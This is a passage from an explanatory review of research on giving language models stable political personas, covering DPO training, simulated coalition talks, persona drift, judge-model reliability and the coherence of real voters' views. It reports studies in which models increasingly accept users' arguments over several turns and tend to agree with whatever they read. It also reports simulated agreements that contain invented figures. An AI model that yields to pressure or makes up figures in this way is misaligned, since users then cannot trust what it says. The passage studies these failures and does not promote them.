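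DPO thus pushes the model away from the rejected answer as well as towards the chosen one. If the rejected answer is neutral, DPO directly weakens the habit of neutrality that developers have trained in. The method has no political direction of its own, and according to Tam, Meta used it in the post-training that made Llama 3.1 so balanced.

Each example in the formula concerns a single prompt, and the total loss is an average over examples, so no term compares the model's answer about the health service with its answer about immigration. Any coherence across issues has to come from the training examples.

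### Digital Pantheon

Van Mulders and colleagues took their examples from the parties' 2019 manifestos. They divided each manifesto into passages and had the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model write at least one question in Dutch that a citizen might ask about each passage. The model also wrote two answers. The chosen answer restated the party's promise in the first person, and the rejected one either argued from an opposing ideology or avoided taking a position.

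They fine-tuned Gemma 3 on the chosen answers and then applied DPO to the pairs. Each party got its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters that the program loads when that party speaks. Each also got its own retrieval store, so the liberals' agent could not retrieve a nationalist promise. On every turn, the program added up to five relevant passages from the party's manifesto to the prompt.

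The agents represented the three parties that actually formed a government: the Flemish nationalist N-VA, the Christian Democrats (CD&V) and the liberal Open Vld. They negotiated 22 policy areas over four rounds, and the researchers ran the simulation three times. The N-VA's fine-tuned model also played the formateur, the politician who leads the talks and drafts the agreement.

A different model, Qwen3.6, then traced 2,629 policy points from the simulated agreements to their origins and compared them with the real 2019 agreement.

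| Origin of the point | Share of all points | Fully in the real agreement | Partly in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party's manifesto, kept intact | 43.7% | 13.9% | 38.9% |
| A party's manifesto, weakened | 13.7% | 4.5% | 42.3% |
| A blend of several parties' promises | 13.7% | 14.2% | 44.7% |
| An agent's opening statement, but no manifesto | 6.8% | 5.6% | 35.2% |
| No source at all | 22.1% | 4.0% | 20.7% |
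| All points | 100% | 9.9% | 35.9% |

Altogether, 57.4% of the points came from a single party's manifesto, and 28.9% were errors that the model could not trace to any manifesto. Many of the errors were invented details, such as a promise to spend 1.15% of national income on education. A debate opponent could discredit a persona that made up figures like this.

These numbers are hard to judge without something to compare them with. The manifesto passages were in the prompt, so retrieval alone might account for most of the 57.4%. Van Mulders and colleagues did not run the simulation with any of the three components removed, leaving this to future work. They mention early trials in which an untuned formateur favoured the moderate parties even when told each party's bargaining power, while a tuned one respected that power. This supports training, but they give no figures, and a formateur tuned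 to speak for the largest party would naturally favour that party.

The comparison with reality is also weaker than it looks. The real negotiators started from the same manifestos, so a program that only copied promises would probably match some of the agreement too. Gemma 3's pretraining data may also have included text about the 2019 agreement. No human checked Qwen3.6's labels, which put contradictions in the same category as omissions. For example, one simulated agreement strengthened Unia, an equality body that the real agreement wound down, and this counted only as absent.

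### A position or an imitation?

Prompting and fine-tuning might both produce partisan answers without giving the model a stable position. In *PoliTune*, an early test of fine-tuning, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) collected posts from Truth Social, which has a mostly conservative audience, and from Democratic-leaning Reddit forums. They used Llama 3 70B to filter the posts, write a question for each and produce one answer from each side. They then tuned smaller models with DPO on about 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning examples.

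Agiza and colleagues asked GPT-4 to place the tuned models' answers to five questions on a left-to-right scale, and also gave the models the Political Compass Test. Both measures moved in the intended directions. Van Mulders and colleagues cite this as a more coherent shift than prompting produces, but Agiza and colleagues did not include a prompted model for comparison.

Some of the published answers are not very coherent either. One DPO-tuned model strongly agreed that controlling inflation is more important than controlling unemployment, which is usually a right-wing priority, but its reasons included "promoting a more equitable economy". A model tuned on the left-leaning posts described itself as a libertarian. These are only examples, but they show how a model can learn one side's phrases without reliably connecting them to that side's positions.

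Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, in *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?* (2025), compared prompting with fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three small models, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, to represent five American political positions: progressive left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative right. Much of the training material came from statements by politicians, grouped by which bills they had sponsored together. The researchers tested the original models with a prompt naming the position, and the fine-tuned models both with and without that prompt.

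On the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, the gap between the progressive left and the centre grew from 2.4 points with prompting to 7.4 with fine-tuning. On another online test, with a scale from −100 to 100, the gap between the two extremes grew from 4 points to 28. Neighbouring positions remained hard to separate. The tuned progressive-left and left-wing models were about one point apart on the compass, and the difference was not statistically significant. Adding the prompt to a tuned model made little difference on these tests.

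In a harder task, the models decided which of 1,000 bills in Congress to co-sponsor. Paschalides and colleagues had placed the real politicians on a scale using their co-sponsorships, so they could place the models on the same scale. They counted a model as a match if it came within one standard deviation of the average politician in its group.

| Version | Matches by the stated rule, out of 15 | Matches marked in the paper |
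|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 7 | 8 |
| Fine-tuned | 7 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned with prompt | 9 | 12 |

The paper concludes that fine-tuning consistently did better than prompting on the bill task, but the matches marked in it don't follow the paper's own rule. By that rule, the tuned models did no better than the prompted ones. This matters because the bill task is the study's closest test of whether a position carries over to a new task. The tuned models had practised answering political questions and identifying what a bill was about, but not voting. If they had acquired a stable outlook, we would expect it to show up in their votes as well.

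The evidence for fine-tuning is strongest where the test resembles the training. It also comes mainly from small models, whose personas sometimes moved the wrong way when prompted. Large models followed both cues in the compass experiments, so they may have less to gain from fine-tuning, although a long debate requires much more of a persona than choosing answers on a questionnaire.

Better training examples might make a persona more coherent. The rejected answers in *Digital Pantheon* and *PoliTune* come mostly from the other political side or from no particular persona, so they teach a model which side to take. To teach it which reasons to give, a developer could also reject answers that take the persona's side for reasons that conflict with its principles. Suppose a persona defends the health service because treatment should depend on need. The rejected answer on immigration would welcome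 foreign workers because only people who pay in deserve treatment, while the chosen answer would welcome them for a reason consistent with treatment based on need. A database of arguments with reliable attack links could supply many such pairs, and the same consistent argument sets could be used for both training and prompts.

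## Does the persona hold together over many issues and long exchanges?

The more arguments a persona has, the harder it is to keep them all consistent. A set of n arguments contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and a conflict in any pair makes the set inconsistent. If each pair has a 1% chance of conflict, independently of the others, the chance that the set has no conflicts is 0.99 raised to the number of pairs.

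| Arguments | Pairs | Expected conflicts | Chance of no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 20 | 190 | 1.9 | 15% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 12.25 | 0.0005% |

The 1% is invented, and real conflicts are unlikely to be independent. An argument that doesn't belong in a persona, such as a case for tax cuts in a socialist's, will probably clash with several of the others. In the extreme case, every conflict would come from stray arguments that each clash with all the others. If the chance of conflict in a pair is still 1%, the chance that neither argument is a stray is 0.99, and the chance that none of 50 is a stray is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. The expected number of conflicts is still about 12, but they all occur in the roughly 22% of sets that contain a stray, and removing one argument would fix most of those sets.

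Assuming independence therefore probably makes large consistent sets look rarer than they are. Other simplifications make them look more common. The calculation ignores conflicts among three or more arguments, and arguments on the same topic have more opportunities to conflict than arguments picked at random. A persona also adds to the set whenever it speaks. If it makes one new claim in each of 20 replies, those claims alone form 190 pairs in its commitment store, even if the designer supplied only five arguments and checked them all.

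### From one issue to the next

A designer could keep the set small by supplying a few opinions and letting the model infer the rest. In *Beyond Demographics*, Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024) tested how well a model can generalise from one opinion. They used a survey in which 564 Americans had rated 64 statements on a six-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true". Factor analysis, a statistical technique, had sorted the statements into nine groups within which people's answers tended to go together. One group covered ghosts and other supernatural matters. Another, labelled "partisan", included statements about gun laws, climate change and trade unions.

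The researchers made a "digital twin" of each respondent by giving a model the person's background, such as age and education. In some runs they also gave it the person's rating of one statement, either from the same group as the statements they were about to ask about or from a different group. They then measured the average gap between the twin's ratings and the person's ratings on other statements, with a smaller gap meaning a closer match.

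| Model | All groups: background only | Plus unrelated opinion | Plus related opinion | Partisan group: background only | Plus unrelated opinion | Plus related opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 1.70 | 1.67 | 1.34 | 1.41 | 1.49 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.29 | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 2.16 | 1.60 | 1.45 | 1.87 | 1.32 |

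A related opinion helped every model, but an unrelated one mostly didn't. The largest gains from a related opinion were on the supernatural, where ChatGPT's gap fell from 2.58 to 1.26. On the partisan statements, those gains were small, between 0.02 and 0.13, and an unrelated opinion made all four models worse. The partisan gains may have been small because the survey recorded political leaning, so the background may already have given the models much of the information in a partisan opinion.

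The test is a limited guide to political personas. The partisan statements were factual claims, such as the claim that states with stricter gun laws have fewer gun deaths, and the twins received ratings without reasons. The factor analysis also required the groups to be uncorrelated, which exaggerates the distance between them. Still, the result suggests that each issue area may need its own arguments. Even the political statements in this survey fell into several groups, with taxes and deportations in one and gun laws and unions in another.

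A persona with five arguments on each of ten issues would have 50 in total, which brings back the problem of scale. Only 100 of the 1,225 pairs of arguments would be on the same issue. Most of the other 1,125 would not conflict, but some would, like the imagined voter's reasons on different issues. The *Question Time* database is unlikely to record such conflicts.

The models in this test are old, and later studies test different things. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) uses belief networks to study whom simulated people choose to follow, and reports that models conform more than humans do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) gave each agent a real participant's initial stance, background and personality, then asked it for the participant's stance after reading some comments. Models did this poorly. Neither experiment shows whether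 a current model would extend one political opinion to other issues any further than GPT-3.5 did.

### Keeping a position under pressure

A persona with good arguments on every issue still has to keep its position when someone argues back. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *PReSS*, measured how often language models do this. They gave models 19 economic statements from the Political Compass Test, each in three versions: on its own, with a supporting argument, and negated with an argument for the negation. A model might first see "Protectionism is sometimes necessary in trade" and later a claim that it is never necessary, followed by a rhetorical question. The model answered in its own words, and a second program classified the answer as agreement or disagreement. A stance counted as stable if the model stayed on the same side of the issue throughout.

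The researchers tested 12 models, including some they had fine-tuned to lean right. Left-leaning models took a stable stance in 48% of cases and right-leaning models in 58%. A model's overall leaning did not reliably predict its stance on individual topics. Left-leaning models took a right-wing stance 27.6% of the time, and right-leaning models took a left-wing one 34.3% of the time.

Some of this instability may come from the model's tendency to agree with whatever it reads, rather than from persuasion. The counter-argument version negates the statement, so a model that agrees with both versions counts as having switched sides. Testing the negated statement without an argument would have separated the two explanations.

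Kabir and colleagues then added a short instruction to answer as a left-leaning or right-leaning person. On most topics, a model took a stable stance in only one direction, whichever persona it had. For Llama 2 13B, this was true of up to 95% of topics. This figure also includes topics where the persona's answer changed sides under pressure, so the model may have followed the instruction at first. But for a debating persona, changing sides under pressure is nearly as bad as ignoring the instruction.

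Fine-tuning three models towards the right had a similar limit. Where a model's stance on a topic had been left-wing but unstable, it became right-wing and stable about 58% of the time, while stable left-wing stances seldom reversed. A persona is therefore likely to be weakest on topics where it contradicts a stable stance of the underlying model, and those topics probably need the most arguments or training examples.

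There is a fairly cheap way to find the topics on which a model has no firm default. Kabir and colleagues asked a model the same question 20 times, grouped the answers by meaning and calculated their entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all 20 answers mean the same thing, H is 0, and if they split evenly between two meanings, H is log 2, about 0.69. In the best case, an unstable stance had higher entropy than a stable one 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One model gave different answers about protectionism, sometimes calling it necessary, sometimes calling it controversial, and sometimes disagreeing with the statement.

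The models named in the paper are small, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and larger or newer ones may be steadier. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put models through role-play scenarios with four stages of pressure and found an average maximum variation of 3.63 points on a 20-point political scale. This variation is modest, but it concerns the models' own leanings, which are easier to maintain than an assigned persona.

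### Five turns of argument

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) put a model with no persona under pressure for five turns. Its opponents were simulated users, played by other models, whose politics ranged from radical left to radical right. In one part of the study, the researchers set each user's politics separately from the position it defended. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it because the state is overreaching.

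The table shows how often the tested model accepted or amplified the user's argument. It could do this without changing sides on the proposition.

| Users | Progressive position | Conservative position |
|---|---|---|
| All, first turn | 40.3% | 7.3% |
| All, fifth turn | 68.4% | 26.7% |
| Left-wing, fifth turn | 80.1% | 37.0% |
| Radical right, fifth turn | 45.9% | 10.8% |

Models yielded more as the conversation went on, and more to progressive positions. The reasons mattered as well as the position, since a left-wing case for a conservative policy swayed the models much more than a radical-right case for the same policy. Human annotators checked that the generated arguments were comparable in quality, although a subtle difference could remain.

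This is only indirect evidence of how a persona would behave, but it suggests that a right-wing persona built on one of these models would be defending positions the model is less likely to accept against arguments it is more likely to accept. Training can change this leaning, though. Elbouanani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia whose political content is further right. After the Wikipedia training, the model was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's. After the Grokipedia training, the difference was −1.2 points.

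The simulated users provide more encouraging evidence. For each proposition and political orientation, GPT-5.6 Sol had written three arguments on each side, and people had checked that they took the right side and fitted the orientation. Each user was therefore a persona with a small set of aligned arguments that at least took the same side, which is close to what Robinson and colleagues proposed. When the researchers inspected 100 complete conversations, 94 stayed coherent for all five turns, with the user still defending its assigned position. Earlier prompts had produced much more repetition. But each user argued about only one proposition, so the check didn't cover whether its reasons would fit its views on the next issue.

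### Debaters who drift together

Two personas with opposite politics can also move each other away from their assigned views, or the model they share can move both. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, wrote backstories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Some debates included a third agent whose only instruction was "You are an American". After each round, every agent rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10, and the program kept these ratings out of the conversation so they couldn't influence it.

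With GPT-3.5, the partisans moved towards the rating of the third agent, which hardly moved. On three of the four topics this agent's rating was closer to the Democrats', so the Republicans changed most. Much of the movement happened in the first round. The partisans also moved this way when the third agent was absent, which suggests that the shift came from the model rather than from anything the agent said. Even two Republicans talking to each other became more moderate. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in England, in which groups of like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters became more polarised.

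They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers from a Republican character and ran the debates again with the original backstories. All the agents shifted toward Republican views. In the strongest version, which used DPO, the third agent's final rating of racism as a problem fell from 8.4 to 0.4, while the model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 59% to 57%. This shift helps a Republican persona but would harm a Democratic one that used the same model. Designers who train for partisanship should therefore give each side its own version of the model, as Van Mulders and colleagues did for the Flemish parties.

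Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, ran a similar experiment with five newer small models and ten rounds of debate. They had another model, Mistral 7B, judge each statement instead of asking the agents for their own ratings. They conclude that Republican agents moved towards the neutral agent while Democratic agents mostly held steady. But with Llama 3.2, the Republican agent kept its strong support for a ban on "partial birth" abortion, and its opposition to gun control eventually hardened.

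How well a persona held also depended on the other agents in the debate. When two Republicans debated alone, one of them usually abandoned its persona and took the opposite side. Adding a neutral agent kept both closer to their expected positions, and on illegal immigration they became more extreme. Bandaru and colleagues found that two Democrats also became more extreme when they debated abortion and gun violence with a neutral agent. This differs from what Taubenfeld and colleagues found, but Bandaru and colleagues ran only ten debates per topic and used one judge model to score them all.

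*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier finding that encouraging agents to debate made their personas less stable, so the instruction to debate may be part of the problem. One response is to keep a persona's opinions outside the language model and update them by a rule, as *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes. A designer could then set how easily a persona's opinions change, which is better than preventing all change, since real people sometimes change their minds.

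### Early and late in a long meeting

Drift can also happen without an opponent. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that models drift from their instructions in as few as eight rounds. The proposed explanation is that a model spreads its attention over all the text it is given, so a persona description at the top carries less weight as the conversation grows. A 500-word description makes up half of the text after 500 words of conversation, but only a tenth after 4,500. The PERSUASIO platform puts the description at the start of every prompt, which keeps it from disappearing but doesn't prevent this dilution.

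The subject of a conversation, as well as its length, can affect how well a persona holds together. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of models playing their normal assistant character for up to 15 turns. The character stayed fairly steady in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted much further when the user discussed emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. An argument about a grieving family's hospital care might therefore cause a persona to drift more than one about tax rates would, although the study did not test political conversations.

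*Point of Order* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2025) reports the longest political test. Merrill and Srivastava collected recordings of appeal court hearings in Washington, DC, school board meetings in Virginia and council meetings in New Zealand. They then had three large models simulate whole meetings, with and without fine-tuning on what the real participants had said. To measure drift, they trained a classifier to identify the speaker of each simulated remark and compared its accuracy on the first and last 10% of the meeting. They also measured how often speakers' comments matched their later votes.

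| Model | Change in speaker identification: prompt only | Fine-tuned | Comments match vote: prompt only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.18 | −0.05 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

The fall of 0.18 is large relative to the classifier's average accuracy on that model's remarks, which was only 0.16. Fine-tuning made the speakers easier to identify overall and prevented most of the decline for GPT-OSS. Qwen's speakers became more recognisable as the meeting went on, perhaps because the later turns looked more like the training examples, which always included earlier dialogue. With only three settings, most of these changes are uncertain.

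The votes are a better test of coherence, and fine-tuning didn't reliably improve the results on that test. In another version, where the researchers labelled every remark with its function, such as proposing a motion, the match between comments and votes was lower after fine-tuning for all three models, falling from 0.93 to 0.74 for Llama. A model can evidently learn to sound like a particular councillor without learning to vote like that councillor. But many simulated meetings never reached a vote, so these figures may rest on few cases.

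The simulations also avoided the hardest part of a long conversation. To save space, the program showed each speaker only the most recent 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. This presumably limited the dilution of the persona description, but it also meant that speakers couldn't see anything they had said before that. They could keep a promise they no longer saw only by chance or because it followed from the description. A commitment store would help, because a list of claims is much shorter than a transcript.

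### Training a model not to contradict itself

If prompting doesn't prevent drift, a developer can train the model to avoid it. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) first defines three measures of consistency. Each uses a judge model that outputs 1 if two pieces of text are consistent and 0 if they aren't.

Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of a persona's lines that fit its description. Line-to-line consistency compares each line with everything the persona has said before:

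C = (1 / (T − 1)) Σ minᵢ₍ᵢ<ₜ₎ J(rᵢ, rₜ), summed over t = 2, …, T

T is the number of lines and rₜ is line t. Because we take the minimum, a line scores 0 if it contradicts even one earlier line. The third measure uses questions about the persona, such as whether it likes crowds, to check whether the conversation and the description imply the same answers.

A model can score high on one measure of consistency and much lower on another. In open-ended conversation, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.99 on line-to-line consistency but only 0.62 on prompt-to-line, so its character was consistent but often didn't match the description. A persona can also have a high average despite a serious failure. If it contradicts itself once in 20 lines, it scores 18/19, or about 0.95, even if the contradiction concerns its main policy.

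Abdulhai and colleagues then used prompt-to-line consistency as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model holds many conversations, the judge scores each of its lines, and training makes high-scoring lines more likely. Prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5% for a chat partner, 37.6% for a patient with a mental health problem and 20.6% for a student. It stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns. Ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations did less well.

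None of these personas was political. The improvement was also measured with the same metric used for training, although people who read ten of the new dialogues agreed that consistency had improved. It would make sense to reward a political persona for line-to-line consistency too, since its description can't cover every claim. But a persona can avoid contradicting itself by repeating itself or saying nothing definite, so a developer would need to combine this reward with one for answering fully, as Phan and colleagues did. Abdulhai and colleagues add that their method may punish reasonable changes of mind.

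### Can a judge model spot a contradiction?

Most of these results depend on one model judging another. Abdulhai and colleagues compared their judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with human raters, but their paper reports two different sets of kappa values. (Kappa, like alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.) The text gives 0.400 for agreement between the judge and people and 0.063 for agreement among people, while the tables give 0.552 and 0.303. In both sets, people agreed with one another less than they agreed with the judge, so it is hard to say what the right answers were. On the question-based measure in open-ended conversation, the judge matched people only 49.6% of the time on a choice between two options.

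Other studies suggest that a judge's reliability depends heavily on what it has to decide. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), a judge's scores for how well a reply embodied a persona correlated with those of three annotators at 0.87 to 0.91. The correlations were only 0.36 to 0.69 for whether the style stayed consistent across turns, and the annotators also agreed poorly with one another. The judges in the five-turn debate study had the narrower task of deciding whether a reply supported the proposition and whether it accepted the user's argument. They scored about 0.91 and 0.93 in F1 against human labels. The findings about giving way over five turns are therefore more reliable than most findings about consistency.

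Judges seem to assess fidelity to a persona more accurately when they score a specific aspect, such as stance or style, than when they give one overall score. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) compares the two methods. On a difficult set of personality profiles, a Llama judge's accuracy by a strict measure was 4% when it gave an overall score and 56% when it scored stance.

Newer models are also better judges. *PersonaEval* (2025) reports that the best models identified the speaker in a dialogue about 69% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's ratings of role-play correlated with those of two annotators at 0.82 and 0.84, nearly as high as the 0.88 correlation between the annotators. But rating a performance is easier than finding a line that contradicts one from 30 turns earlier.

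Even a good judge can report many false contradictions because it has to make so many comparisons. Checking 20 claims against one another takes 190 judgements, so a judge that wrongly reports a conflict 5% of the time would report, on average, nine or ten contradictions in a consistent transcript. Researchers could test such a judge before using it on political personas by planting contradictions in consistent transcripts, some between stances and some only between reasons, and counting how many it finds and how many it reports falsely.

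## Are real people's political views that coherent?

Political scientists have doubted for sixty years that most people's political views are coherent. Converse argued in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) that only a small minority of Americans, mostly educated and politically active, held opinions that fit together as an ideology. If this is still roughly true, a persona built from consistent arguments resembles that minority rather than the typical voter.

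When opinions are constrained, one predicts another, so someone who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes nationalising industries. To measure constraint, Converse compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a national sample from the same year. Both groups answered similar questions on seven issues. He then calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were associated, with 0 meaning not at all and 1 meaning perfectly.

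| Average association | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between domestic and foreign issues | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between issues and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Voters' opinions on one domestic issue predicted their opinions on other domestic issues slightly less well than candidates' opinions on domestic issues predicted their opinions on foreign policy.

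Interviews from 1956 gave similar results. Only 2.5% of people judged parties and candidates by an abstract standard such as liberal versus conservative, and another 9% mentioned one without relying on it much. The largest group, 42%, judged them by which social groups they would help. Another 24% mostly credited or blamed them for good or bad times, and 22.5% said nothing about policy. One man called himself a strong socialist because socialists stood for the working man against the rich, but he wanted private business to run housing and electric power. A filter that kept only left-wing arguments would not produce a persona with this mix of views.

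Converse thought that logic explains little of the constraint that exists among people's opinions. Even where logic links opinions, as with taxes, spending and borrowing, people may not notice. For example, Americans who wanted more welfare tended to be keener than others on cutting taxes. He thought most constraint was social. A few people put an ideology together, and everyone else receives it as a package, learning "what goes with what" much more easily than why. A persona built from arguments starts with the reasons that, in his account, most voters lack.

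### Noisy answers and sorted partisans

Some of the disorder may come from the surveys. People misread questions, or choose between "agree" and "strongly agree" almost at random, and this kind of noise weakens every correlation. If two opinions truly correlate at r, and the answers have reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂ (the share of their variance that isn't noise), the survey will show

r × √(ρ₁ρ₂)

If the true correlation between people's views on two issues is 0.5 and half the variation in their answers is noise, a survey will show a correlation of only 0.25. Averaging four equally noisy questions on each issue would raise this to 0.40, because random errors partly cancel out. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) cite Christopher Achen (1975) and Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder (2008) as attributing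 part of the apparent instability in the public's views to such errors.

The public may also have changed. In *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, Freeze and Montgomery (2015) used panel surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, each of which questioned the same people repeatedly, and found surprisingly stable preferences and increasing ideological thinking. They call the older picture overstated and outdated, so Converse's numbers are a poor guide to how constrained a simulated public should be today.

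However, the public can become more partisan without becoming more ideological. Delia Baldassarri and Andrew Gelman (2008) described Americans who had sorted themselves into the party that matched their opinions without becoming ideologically constrained. Suppose party correlates at 0.4 with opinions on taxes and with opinions on immigration, and nothing else connects the two issues. The two opinions then correlate at only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The parties would look clearly divided on each issue, but a voter's view on taxes would still be a poor predictor of their view on immigration.

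### Simulated publics are too orderly

Bang and colleagues used three American surveys to test whether simulated publics have this loose structure. In the first, 622 people recruited online answered 14 questions about climate, banks, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. In the 2024 General Social Survey, 856 people answered 12 questions on subjects such as abortion, crime and redistribution. In the third, 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas.

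The researchers told a model each test respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and had it answer in that person's place. Two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 26B, took all three surveys, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol took only the first. The table shows how closely the simulated publics matched the real respondents, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The last column gives the same measure for a second group of real people.

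| Ratio to real respondents | Qwen | Gemma | GPT-6.1-Sol | Other real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.58–2.36 | 2.04–3.23 | 4.65 | 0.98–1.08 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.39–1.84 | 1.56–1.76 | 2.23 | 0.98–1.09 |
| Spread of opinion within parties | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 | 1.00–1.04 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 2.46–3.18 | 3.21–4.30 | 7.56 | 1.01–1.20 |

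Every simulated public had more constrained views than the real one. Given a persona's party, a model could apparently fill in almost all of the persona's other views, on veterans' care as well as on climate. Bang and colleagues compare the result to a population of Converse's ideologues.

GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on all four measures, so using a more capable model doesn't seem to solve the problem. But it was also the only model that answered all 14 questions in one reply, and seeing its earlier answers as it wrote the later ones may have made its answers more consistent. The open models answered each question separately, so we can't tell from this study how much of the difference is due to the model and how much to the procedure.

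Correlations between unrelated issues fell by at most about 15% when the model was told that real people often hold mixed views that don't follow a party line. This instruction also made members of the same party even more alike, presumably because the model gave them all similar mixed views.

### Why randomness doesn't help

Another common remedy is to reduce the correlations by making the answers more random, for instance by raising the temperature, a setting that increases the chance of less likely answers. Suppose two opinions correlate at 0.2 among real people but at 0.4 among personas that always repeat their answers. If we add noise until it makes up half the variance of each answer, the formula above gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the simulated public seems to match the real one.

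The mismatch appears when we ask the same questions again. The personas' second answers would correlate with their first at only 0.5, and real people are usually steadier than that. Psychologists call this correlation test-retest reliability. For a simulated person it can be calculated directly from the model's probabilities:

reliability = variance between persons / (variance between persons + variance within a person)

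Real people differ from their party in ways that last. A Democrat who dislikes environmental regulation this week will probably still dislike it next week. Noise also makes personas differ from their party, but the differences change each time someone asks.

Most respondents in the first survey answered the same questions again ten days later, which gave Bang and colleagues a human benchmark. With Qwen, they tried a higher temperature, instructions to be diverse, several kinds of backstory, and unequal weights for the personas. These personas reached only 33% to 59% of human reliability. When the questions were repeated, 15% to 18% of their answers moved to the other side of the scale, compared with 8% for real people. A researcher who surveyed these personas twice would therefore record much opinion change that had not happened.

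The remedies aren't the only cause of the unreliability, since Qwen's plain personas were already at 52%. Gemma's answers were much steadier, and raising the temperature barely changed their reliability or their excess correlation. GPT-6.1-Sol's personas were at least as reliable as people. Unreliability therefore depends on the model and how its answers are read, but all three models produced too much constraint.

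### Departures that last

Bang and colleagues propose a four-step remedy called Latent-Predisposition Personas, which gives each persona its own departures from the party line and keeps them fixed.

First, a program randomly assigns each persona three kinds of characteristic:

- a level of political engagement, which is high for 25% of personas, medium for 35% and low for 40%;
- the importance of six values, such as tradition, security and personal success;
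- a position on each issue relative to people with similar politics, from "noticeably more liberal" through "about the same" to "noticeably more conservative".

How much a persona departs from the views of its fellow partisans depends on its political engagement, as Converse's theory suggests it should. Highly engaged personas have no stated departures. Those with medium engagement are "about the same" as their fellow partisans on 48% of issues, and those with low engagement on only 19%. One persona in the paper, a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics, is noticeably more liberal than similar people on regulating banks, noticeably more conservative on taxes and somewhat more conservative on climate.

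In the second step, the model reads this description and the program records the probability it gives to each possible answer. The third step, sharpening, raises each probability p to the power 1/0.15 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This turns a lead of 60% to 40% into one of about 94% to 6%, so the persona will give the same answer nearly every time.

The fourth step adjusts the totals to match published survey results, either for the whole public or separately for Democrats, independents and Republicans. If too many simulated Democrats strongly agree with a proposal, the program shifts some of that probability to the next answer, keeping the personas in the same order. No step uses a real individual's answers, although the researchers used individual answers from half of the first survey to choose their settings.

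To compare the methods fairly, they adjusted each one until its personas were 90% as reliable as people. They then measured how far the correlations among all the personas' answers were from those among people's answers, so a lower score means a closer match.

| Survey | Model | Two human samples | New method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | Qwen | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| First survey | Gemma | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
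| General Social Survey | Qwen | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| General Social Survey | Gemma | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Federal spending | Qwen | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Federal spending | Gemma | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The new method had the lowest error every time, though on the spending survey the differences were within sampling error. Its results still matched human responses much less closely than two human samples matched each other.

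The departures on particular issues mattered most. Without them, the error on the first survey rose from 1.68 to 1.85 for Qwen and from 1.84 to 2.36 for Gemma. (These figures are for the chosen settings, so they differ slightly from the table.) Replacing the political characteristics with hobbies and daily routines raised the error further, so longer descriptions don't explain the gain. Including the values lowered the error for Qwen but raised it for Gemma.

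Linking departures to engagement made the personas more reliable but slightly increased the error on the first survey, so it only modestly supports Converse. In the human data, strong partisans were no steadier than independents. Bang and colleagues infer from this that less engaged people have stable opinions too, but partisanship is a poor measure of engagement. Converse found that independents outnumbered strong partisans among the most politically sophisticated people.

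### Where the remedy falls short

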